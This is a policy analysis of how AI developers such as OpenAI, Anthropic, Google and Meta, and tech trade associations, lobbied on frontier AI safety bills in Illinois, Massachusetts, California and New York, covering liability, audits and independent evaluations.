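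The bill would have removed negligence as a ground for holding a developer liable. If careless safeguards let someone build a weapon that killed 200 people, the victims' families would have had to prove recklessness or intent. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill also had no way to enforce the safety plans.

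OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, including through self-harm.

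One possible explanation is the lawsuits against OpenAI. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* connects the company's lobbying to wrongful-death suits by families of people who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. But SB 3444 would not have helped OpenAI in those suits, because it covered deaths only when 100 or more people were killed or seriously injured. The suits give OpenAI a clearer reason to dislike SB 3261, which would have made liability for a child's self-harm explicit.

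The liability shield was worth more to a company that thought a catastrophe was more likely. A developer that saw a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of negligently causing $10 billion in damage would value the protection at about $100,000 a year. If it saw a 1 in 100 chance, it would value the protection at about $100 million a year. OpenAI could therefore have supported the shield while sincerely believing that its models could cause a disaster, although one might expect a company with that belief to want careless developers to pay for the damage they cause.

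Anthropic would have received the same protection as OpenAI, so opposing the bill went against its immediate financial interest. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that it believed what it said. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it. If Anthropic considers itself more careful than its rivals, it may also expect liability to cost them more. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the last action that the Illinois General Assembly records.

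### What a firm sells

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. They can't then monitor how people use the copies, add safeguards to them or take them back. A rule that makes developers responsible for what happens after release, or that limits who may receive a model, is much harder on them than on a company that keeps its weights and sells access. These developers are likely to oppose such rules and argue that openness makes models safer.

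Companies that mainly sell software to other businesses don't want to be responsible for everything their customers do, or to lose sales because a law scares customers off. These customers are deployers, meaning organisations that use a model in their own products or services, and laws often give deployers and developers separate duties. Software vendors are therefore likely to ask for a clear division of duties and for rules on risky uses of AI, such as in medicine or hiring, more than for rules on how companies train models.

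Both patterns appear in the comments that companies sent to the White House about its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. The government asked for comments in February 2025 and published 10,068 of them. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the published comments, from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital bodies, six industry associations and 14 other organisations. They also used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the full set.

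The model sorted each comment into Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society, and assigned it up to two of six "worldviews". An "accelerationist", for example, wants speed and little regulation, while a "safety advocate" puts preventing catastrophes first. Carvão and colleagues dropped 485 comments with no useful policy content. Of the remaining 9,583, 16 came from Big Tech and 249 from Small Tech, which included venture capital.

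They concluded that the private sector is "far from monolithic". Almost all the companies wanted American leadership in AI, and many asked for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. They differed on most of the rest:

- OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards acceleration.
- Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and documentation, though they too preferred voluntary measures.
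- Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. One, True Ventures, attacked liability rules that would make developers pay for "downstream harms".
- Anthropic was the notable exception in advocating safety rules. It argued that the government should require companies like itself to test their models if there is evidence of critical national security risks.

Companies' positions on open weights closely follow their businesses. Meta, which releases its weights, opposed export controls on them. IBM argued that when more people examine open models, they are more likely to find and fix flaws. Anthropic, which doesn't release its weights, wanted export restrictions on certain weights. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one. IBM also asked for a clear distinction between developers' and deployers' duties, and preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory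 third-party audits, as one would expect of a company that sells to businesses.

The six associations mostly asked for voluntary, harmonised standards. Carvão and colleagues found them closer to established technology companies than to venture capital, and thought the associations were trying to unite the industry without alienating any part of it. This fits the idea that associations resort to general principles when their members disagree.

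The evidence for a divided industry comes mainly from the close reading, because 16 large companies are too few for statistics to add much. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 99 percent of organisation types and 85 percent of worldviews, so the labels were fairly consistent, though they could still be wrong. The classification also put every trade association under civil society, so the larger dataset can't be used to compare associations with companies.

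The request for comments may have made companies sound more alike than they are. It was prompted by an executive order that called for removing barriers to American AI leadership, so a company that wanted influence had good reason to write about leadership and not mention any regulation it would accept.

### Reputation and belief

A company can benefit from taking a public position on a bill even if the bill fails. Some AI researchers care deeply about catastrophic risk and can easily find work elsewhere, and customers such as banks want suppliers they can defend to their own regulators. Microsoft told the White House that broad adoption of AI depends on trust in the technology and in the organisations that use it. A company mainly protecting its reputation should prefer positions that staff and customers will notice, and put less effort into technical clauses. Gizmodo attributes some of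 Anthropic's support for safety rules to marketing.

Executives may also sincerely believe what they say about safety. If they believe that an advanced model could kill many people, they have reason to want rules for every company, because their own caution doesn't protect the public from a competitor's model. They can still disagree about what the rules should be. One company might trust outside evaluators hired under state law, while another might think that only federal experts with access to classified information can do the evaluations.

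A company's stated belief in a policy is more credible if the company keeps its position after the politics change. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, when safety was a priority for many governments, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By 2026 it was warning states against excessive regulation, but it still supported some government oversight. Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that the companies building them should have binding duties.

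### The Massachusetts evaluations

Massachusetts came closer than any other state to requiring that kind of testing itself. The state Senate put frontier AI rules into an economic development bill, and in July 2026 Senator Rush offered an amendment that made them much stricter. Under the text in Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), large frontier developers would have three recurring duties:

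- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and update it at least every 180 days;
- hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with most of the law's other requirements;
- hire independent evaluators to assess each category of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

The evaluators would do much more than an Illinois auditor, who only checks compliance. They would get access to the developer's most capable models and judge the danger for themselves, including whether the models could automate AI research. They would also publish a report, with some redactions, stating whether they disagree with the developer's account of the risks. Developers could pay them at market rates, but could not make payment depend on the result.

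*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) puts the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Fernandez wrote that it raises safety standards while allowing innovation to continue. The safety organisations Encode and Secure AI Project also support it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

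OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear. The amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation, which weakens this argument. Delays would have to arise indirectly, for instance if engineers spent weeks answering evaluators' questions or a company held back a model because it feared a bad report.

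OpenAI also argues that states should pass matching laws until there is a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In August its executives urged Massachusetts to consider annual audits like those in Illinois. But Illinois had departed from the earlier California and New York laws by adding audits, and Lehane praised it for doing so. So OpenAI probably objects in Massachusetts less to variation between states than to what the evaluations involve. A week before the Senate amendment, Lehane had written that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

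Google objects that no standards exist for independent model evaluations, which leaves both the results and compliance uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter item based on reporting by The Information. The bill's timetable partly supports this objection. Evaluations would start on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The attorney general would have to publish standards for evaluators, but would have up to a year after the act takes effect to develop a plan for them.

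CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) had made a similar argument before the amendment. On 1 July, they opposed a version that required annual audits (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). They wrote that no credible system of auditors yet exists and that Massachusetts should study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. They also warned about the burden on small businesses and startups, although the audit requirement they described applied only to large frontier developers.

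| | Annual compliance audit | Evaluation every 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | supports | supports |
| OpenAI | supports, on the Illinois model | opposes |
| Google | – | opposes |
| CCIA and SIIA | oppose | – |

The trade associations had objected to the kind of rule that OpenAI later presented as the reasonable alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), so their disagreement with it seems to come from who its members are. Google, whose argument is consistent with CCIA's, was a member in 2021 and may still be one.

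The Senate passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. The House version, which passed 148 to 2 on 8 July, had no frontier AI rules. Six legislators, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been negotiating a common text since 30 July.

*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still stuck on 3 December and that the bill will die if both chambers don't pass a final version by 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to agree.

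### Interest or belief?

Commercial interests explain the industry's broad divisions well enough that most can be predicted without knowing what executives believe about catastrophe. Companies that release open weights defend the practice, companies that sell to deployers want rules that clearly divide duties between seller and deployer, and investors in startups oppose costs that startups can't afford.

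The interests of OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to distinguish. Both are large enough to meet every threshold, both keep their most capable models closed, and SB 3444 would have shielded both from liability. If compliance costs and liability alone determined their positions, they should have taken similar positions on the two bills. The remaining differences are the lawsuits against OpenAI, Anthropic's arrangement with METR, and Anthropic's reputation for caution, which it may be protecting for commercial reasons. These could explain the split, but Anthropic's beliefs explain its positions at least as well, particularly its opposition to a liability shield that would have protected it.

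The two explanations are also hard to separate. A reputation for caution helps a company recruit people who worry about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's interest in that reputation may therefore come partly from its staff's worries about the risk.

Interest and belief would be easier to tell apart if a company's interest changed while its leaders' stated view of the risk stayed the same. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, the Massachusetts evaluations would be a greater burden for it, and continued support would be stronger evidence of belief than its support is now. If OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators several times a year and then dropped its objections, existing practice would look like the better explanation for its position. OpenAI's stated reason can also be tested more directly. It says that testing belongs with the federal government, so it should support a federal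 bill with evaluations as frequent, independent and public as those in Massachusetts. If it found new reasons to oppose that bill, its concern about who does the testing would look less sincere.

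## What did firms and associations say about the California and New York bills?

California and New York took up frontier AI bills before Illinois and Massachusetts did. California's record is especially useful because committee staff list the organisations that registered each position and print long extracts from their letters. Readers can often tell which draft an organisation was responding to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

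### SB 1047: shared complaints, different conclusions

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. Cloud companies would have had to assess whether customers planned to train a covered model. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones.

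Associations opposed the California bill almost from the start. On 26 March the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) argued in a coalition letter to senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. On 8 May SIIA (2024) joined CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and six other associations in a longer letter. They objected to vague standards, to a new state regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models.

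The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many AI developers agreed. The signatories included associations of advertisers and land title companies, whose members don't train frontier models. Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber lobbyist, signed on behalf of everyone.

The large developers wrote separately. In June, Meta's Rob Sherman complained about a requirement to meet "standards that don't exist" and unrealistic duties for open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google registered as "oppose unless amended", while Meta registered only "concerns".

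Anthropic's first position was closer to these critics than its later reputation might suggest. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) registered "support if amended" and wrote that it would not support the bill as it stood. Its letter asked for so many changes that it overlapped heavily with the associations' letter from May:

- **State standards.** Both thought it too early for a state to dictate safety practices, because nobody yet knew which ones worked.
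- **The regulator.** Both objected to the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic wanted to abolish it.
- **Cloud customers.** Both said the checks on customers duplicated or conflicted with federal work.
- **Penalties.** Both objected to perjury provisions and to making a developer delete a model.

The trade associations and Anthropic disagreed about liability. The associations wanted the person who meant to do harm to be liable. Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe, even when someone else had misused the model.

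CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members in August, compared a developer to an engine designer held liable for a dangerous car that someone else later built. Anthropic accepted a similar point about laptop makers, who can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to try. The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on how well such training works and whether it survives modification by others. Anthropic's argument is weaker against developers who release their weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

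### The August amendments

In mid-August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. It replaced the Frontier Model Division with a smaller Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would no longer count as its developers, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred.

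On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, but it still worried about the rules for auditors, the attorney general's power to seek injunctions, and the checks on cloud customers, which the committee had left in. Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill, so calling the letter an endorsement overstates its support.

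OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts. It wanted states to work on narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. The two companies thus disagreed more about whether it was safe to wait for Congress than about whether the risks were real.

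The associations still opposed the bill after the amendments. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it. The next day, CalChamber and its allies told Assembly members that they "strongly oppose" the bill and that no amount of clarification could fix it. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 41 to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024). On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of 14 organisations, including TechNet, CCIA and the National Venture Capital Association.

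In that letter, the associations objected to liability "regardless of culpability". They also objected to the bill's requirement of "reasonable care", but that requirement is itself a test of culpability, since a developer meets it by taking reasonable care. Their argument about uncertainty was better, because a developer can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable when the technology is new. Their claim that the bill would reach far beyond large developers needs some qualification, because startups would seldom have trained a covered model, though they could have lost access to open models if Meta and others had stopped releasing them.

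A second coalition went further and questioned whether there was any danger. In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and others called mass-casualty harms from AI "theoretical" and cited research that language models pose no existential threat. This was awkward for Google, because its subsidiary YouTube had recently been a NetChoice member, while Google's own membership of the Frontier Model Forum committed it to acknowledging such risks. Google and NetChoice both opposed SB 1047 but described the risk differently.

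In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), Chamber of Progress is unusually frank about how it reaches its positions. It says that its corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto, and that it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree". This comes close to letting staff decide the positions. The arrangement may also suit the partners, since each can say that a position isn't its own.

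The AI Alliance also backed a veto because of the burden on open-source development. The bill had one prominent supporter in the industry, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Like the associations, he thought that a focus on the largest and most expensive models would miss smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. But contrary to OpenAI's main argument, he thought California had a role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He then appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener based his next bill on their report.

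### SB 53: a bill much closer to Anthropic's proposal

SB 53 dropped most of what had made SB 1047 controversial. Under the text of 5 September 2025, a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had annual revenue above $500 million would have to:

- publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
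- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives were in imminent danger;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

Smaller companies that trained frontier models had lighter duties. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation.

SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024. In a letter that month, Anthropic proposed that companies publish safety protocols and decide for themselves what went into them, with the state mainly enforcing honesty. It also asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, and for whistleblower rules that covered employees but not contractors. SB 53 included all of these, but not the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

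In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement for annual third-party audits to the California bill, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. The requirement had been removed by September. The committee's later analysis lists the removal among changes made to satisfy opponents, but doesn't name the opponents who asked for it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text. It wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. It suggested improvements, including more detail about tests and power for regulators to update the rules, but didn't ask for the audits to be restored. Anthropic's support for audits in Illinois the following year therefore went beyond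 what it had publicly sought in California.

TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber had registered "oppose unless amended" in July. Their letter at the time expected that amendments could solve the problems, and the September text met many of their requests:

- It defined a frontier model, where the July text had covered a developer's foundation models more generally.
- It took away the attorney general's power to redefine which companies were covered.
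- It merged overlapping definitions of danger and exempted information that was already public.
- It excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules.
- It let developers use their existing model documentation as a transparency report.
- It protected statements made reasonably and in good faith from penalties for being false.

The three associations thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but kept the same registered position. They still wanted 60 days to correct violations, clearer limits on responsibility for models that others had modified, and more protection for trade secrets. Some of their objections were weak. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive, but that was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. They also complained about having to send the state a summary of internal risks every three months, although the bill let a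 developer propose another reasonable schedule.

In 2024, the associations had warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups. In 2025, they complained that SB 53's size threshold left out small developers, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. The two complaints can be reconciled, because the associations had argued all along that a model's capabilities matter more than its size. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But the associations were objecting to an exemption that should have appealed to their small members, which suggests that the larger members' interests, or a general principle applied by staff, counted for more.

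The July letter had also acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned the Legislature against giving some companies a competitive advantage. Associations rarely put such divisions in writing. The letter didn't name the companies that disagreed. The items under that heading included incident deadlines, confidentiality and how to divide responsibility between developers and companies that modify their models, so those two groups may have been the ones that disagreed.

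Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright in both July and September. In a letter printed in July, Chamber of Progress objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which wasn't in the 8 July text, so it had probably written about an earlier draft. The committee cautioned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber had updated theirs, because their letter discusses the 5 September amendments.

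OpenAI is harder to classify because it appears in neither of the committee's lists and accounts of its position conflict. In August 2025, Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom on its behalf, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Some observers counted this as opposition to SB 53, but the letter didn't name the bill and is better described as a request for a way to comply through other rules, similar to the one in the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI backed the next year. SB 53 partly met this request by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal standards. After Newsom signed it on 29 September, OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, though this doesn't show that OpenAI had wanted the bill to pass.

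Meta also waited until the Legislature had passed SB 53, then said the bill was a step in the right direction, with areas for improvement.

### The RAISE Act: the text changed after passage

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, the Act required large developers to have safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it was stricter. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The June text also required audits. An industry-backed political committee later campaigned against the Act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

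CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance opposed the New York bill. CCIA and Tech:NYC asked Governor Hochul to veto it, arguing that it could conflict with federal policy and restrict AI development too broadly, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Institute's comparison of AI companies says Meta opposed the bill "through multiple affiliated groups". That overstates the evidence, which shows only that Meta helped found Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance and belonged to CCIA.

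Anthropic didn't endorse the June text either, and its policy head, Jack Clark, criticised the bill. That was consistent with Anthropic's earlier positions. The year before, it had asked California to drop a 72-hour deadline, arguing that the deadline would distract people trying to deal with an incident.

Hochul negotiated with the legislature for months after the vote. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes in the next session, and the RAISE Act became law this way in December 2025. The agreed version closely followed California's SB 53. It cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it dropped the audits. It isn't publicly known who persuaded Hochul to drop the audits. The associations had requested a veto, so the result was a compromise for them, though it removed much of what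 set the Act apart from SB 53.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the Act, and both called for federal legislation as well.

### Which of these are true divergences?

The table gives each organisation's position and its date where one is known. A dash means that no position is on record.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | support if amended (July); benefits "likely outweigh" costs (Aug) | support (Sept) | critical of June text; supportive at signing |
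| OpenAI | oppose (Aug) | unregistered; sought other ways to comply (Aug) | supportive at signing |
| Google | oppose unless amended | – | – |
| Meta | concerns (June) | positive remark after passage | – |
| TechNet | oppose (May); veto (Sept) | oppose unless amended (July, Sept) | – |
| CCIA | oppose (May); veto (Sept) | oppose unless amended (July, Sept) | veto (June) |
| CalChamber | oppose (March); veto (Sept) | oppose unless amended (July, Sept) | – |
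| Chamber of Progress | veto (Aug) | oppose (July, Sept) | – |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | oppose (May); veto (Aug, Sept) | oppose (July, Sept) | – |
| NetChoice | veto (Aug) | – | – |
| AI Alliance | veto | – | oppose |
| Tech:NYC | – | – | veto |

Only two of the contrasts in the table involve a member contradicting its association, and both are between Anthropic and TechNet.

SB 53 is the clearer example of a split between a firm and its trade association. Anthropic endorsed the September text, and within days TechNet registered "oppose unless amended" on the same text. Anthropic was probably still a TechNet member at the time. Their positions were fairly close, because TechNet was asking for further changes rather than opposing the bill outright. They disagreed about whether those changes were worth holding up the bill.

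The difference between TechNet's and Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 changed between May and September. TechNet signed the May letter before Anthropic joined, so the difference then reflected only who belonged to the association. In July, neither organisation wanted the existing text to become law, although Anthropic's position was "support if amended" and TechNet's was "oppose". By September, TechNet was asking for a veto of a bill that Anthropic thought was probably worth having, but the disagreement was mild because Anthropic still had doubts. OpenAI, also a TechNet member, agreed with the association, so TechNet could not have matched both companies' positions.

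Anthropic disagreed with CCIA and Chamber of Progress over SB 53 because the associations represent a different set of interests from Anthropic's own, as far as the membership records show. Google was silent on SB 53 and the RAISE Act while associations it helped fund opposed them, but this is weak evidence of Google's own view.

After the vote on SB 53, Meta called the bill a step in the right direction. CCIA, a trade association to which Meta belonged, had wanted amendments. It is unclear whether the two disagreed, since a company can see a bill as a step in the right direction and still want it amended. Meta's remark also came too late to affect whether the bill passed.

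The associations attacked the June version of the New York bill, while OpenAI and Anthropic praised the final version, so the apparent split between them comes mostly from changes to the text.

### Did the associations soften?

TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber softened their position between the two California bills. They called SB 1047 "broken at its core" and by the end refused to discuss amendments, but they proposed detailed amendments to SB 53 and acknowledged the ones that were adopted. The most likely reason seems to be that SB 53 was narrower, although the politics had changed too. Newsom had promised some kind of safety law when he vetoed SB 1047, and his experts had recommended many of SB 53's provisions. An association that rejected the whole approach would have risked losing its influence over the details.

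Narrowing a bill while it was under consideration had less effect. The associations criticized SB 1047 more harshly after the August amendments, and their registered position on SB 53 stayed the same from July to September despite all the changes they had won. If they had been holding out for a few essential changes, they would probably have moved to neutral once they got most of them. Keeping the position makes more sense as a way to bargain for the rest, and they gave up little by doing so, since the committee printed their remaining requests either way.

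No association is known to have changed its registered position on any of the three bills because a member endorsed it. SB 53 is a weak test of whether endorsements have that effect, because Anthropic endorsed it only three days before the committee's September hearing, which left most associations too little time to consult their members again. SB 53's list of opponents grew between July and September. The Consumer Technology Association and the "Business Software Association" (presumably BSA) had joined the list by the time the bill had lost its audits and most of its fines. The longer list does not necessarily mean that the industry liked the narrower bill less, because bills that are about to pass attract attention from groups that ignored them earlier.

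## Why did associations oppose the Illinois audit law that OpenAI and Anthropic backed?

California and New York both considered requiring AI developers to hire outside auditors, but dropped the idea before their laws were final. Illinois kept the requirement in Senate Bill 315, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill with the audits included. The associations had objected to many parts of the California bills, but in Illinois nearly all the associations focused on the audits.

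### What the law requires

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting any companies under common control. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must:

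- publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and follow it, from 1 January 2028;
- summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state a summary of any risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- hire an independent auditor each year, also from 2028.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

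The audit covers more than whether a developer follows its own framework, though supporters often describe it that way. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which also covers the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but does not test the models or decide whether the framework is strict enough.

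### How the bill passed

Senate Bill 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025. On 11 May 2026 its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with frontier AI rules. By then legislators had been negotiating in private for months with OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that also required child protection plans for chatbots, and Anthropic supported the House version. Edly-Allen said she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, but Moore doesn't report whose they were.

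OpenAI announced its support for the bill on 13 May, and an Anthropic lobbyist, James Hartmann, told the Senate Executive Committee that his company supported it too. The bill's text at that point was in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). Its audit clause was less strict than the final one about who could be an auditor, but stricter on developers in other ways.

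| | Text of 11 May | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | from 2027 | from 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | no requirement | must be demonstrated, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety |
| Auditor's independence | no detailed rules | neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result |
| Confidentiality | auditor sees unredacted material as necessary | developer may also require on-site review and restrict notes and copies |
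| State's copy of the report | redactions only where federal law requires them | redactions also for trade secrets, security and public safety |

OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the audits before the Senate settled who could perform them. Anthropic was among those that asked for amendments, but the changes it wanted aren't known. The extra year and the stronger confidentiality rules would suit any developer that had to be audited.

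TechNet commented on a nearly final version of the bill, which matters when comparing its position with its members'. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Edly-Allen filed a second amendment on 19 May and that the committee approved it 13 to 0 the next day. At that hearing, TechNet's Ninia Linero said the group remained concerned about the audits. Edly-Allen then filed two more amendments. The Senate adopted all four on 21 May and passed the bill 52 to 5. The X Radio still listed TechNet among the critics the following week, but it quoted Linero's statement from the hearing.

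The House made no changes to the bill. Its Executive Committee approved it 12 to 0 on 26 May, the day NetChoice submitted testimony against it, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### No auditors and no standards

The associations mainly argued that nobody is yet qualified to do the audits and that there is no agreed way to do them. In a letter to Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote that companies could break the law simply because there weren't enough auditors to hire. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) warned that without a trusted framework the audits could become "process for process's sake".

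CCIA and NetChoice wrote, in almost the same words, that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, and both listed certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms as missing. NetChoice used the passage on 26 May and CCIA on 5 June. Either one copied the other or both worked from a shared draft, so Pritzker shouldn't have counted their letters as two independent assessments of the audit market.

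The argument has some merit. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and none exist specifically for the safety of frontier models. Accountants' general rules about evidence and independence would help, but they don't cover how to tell whether a developer has applied its safeguards properly. Section 10 also makes no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor.

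The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, replies that the delay until 2028 gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law will itself encourage people to develop expertise and methods. The point about incentives seems right. Few companies will train staff to perform audits that nobody has to buy, so without a requirement the market might never appear. The market also doesn't have to be large, because the law covers only a handful of developers and each needs one audit a year.

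The associations didn't mention that a small market could make auditors dependent on a few clients. If six developers hire three audit firms, each firm may rely on two clients for most of its income from this work. The law forbids payment that depends on the result, but it can't stop an auditor from worrying about next year's contract. The more likely problem is therefore that developers find auditors easily but the audits are too lenient.

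CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, citing Virginia and Connecticut, as it did in Massachusetts a month later. It wanted the state to find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent and accountable, and whether it should license them. These are sensible questions, but Virginia is studying a harder kind of assessment. By CCIA's own description, the organisations Virginia is studying would assess AI systems against standards meant to prevent injury and property damage. The Illinois audits would check whether a company has done what it published, which is easier than deciding whether its product is safe. Illinois could also carry out a study before 2028 and keep the deadline. NetChoice wanted audits to begin only after a study was finished and the "foundational elements" were in place, which would have left the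 start date open.

### How subjective would the audits be?

TechNet objected that the auditors' judgements would be too subjective. NYU Stern responds that the audit is modest, because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework and doesn't evaluate what a model can do.

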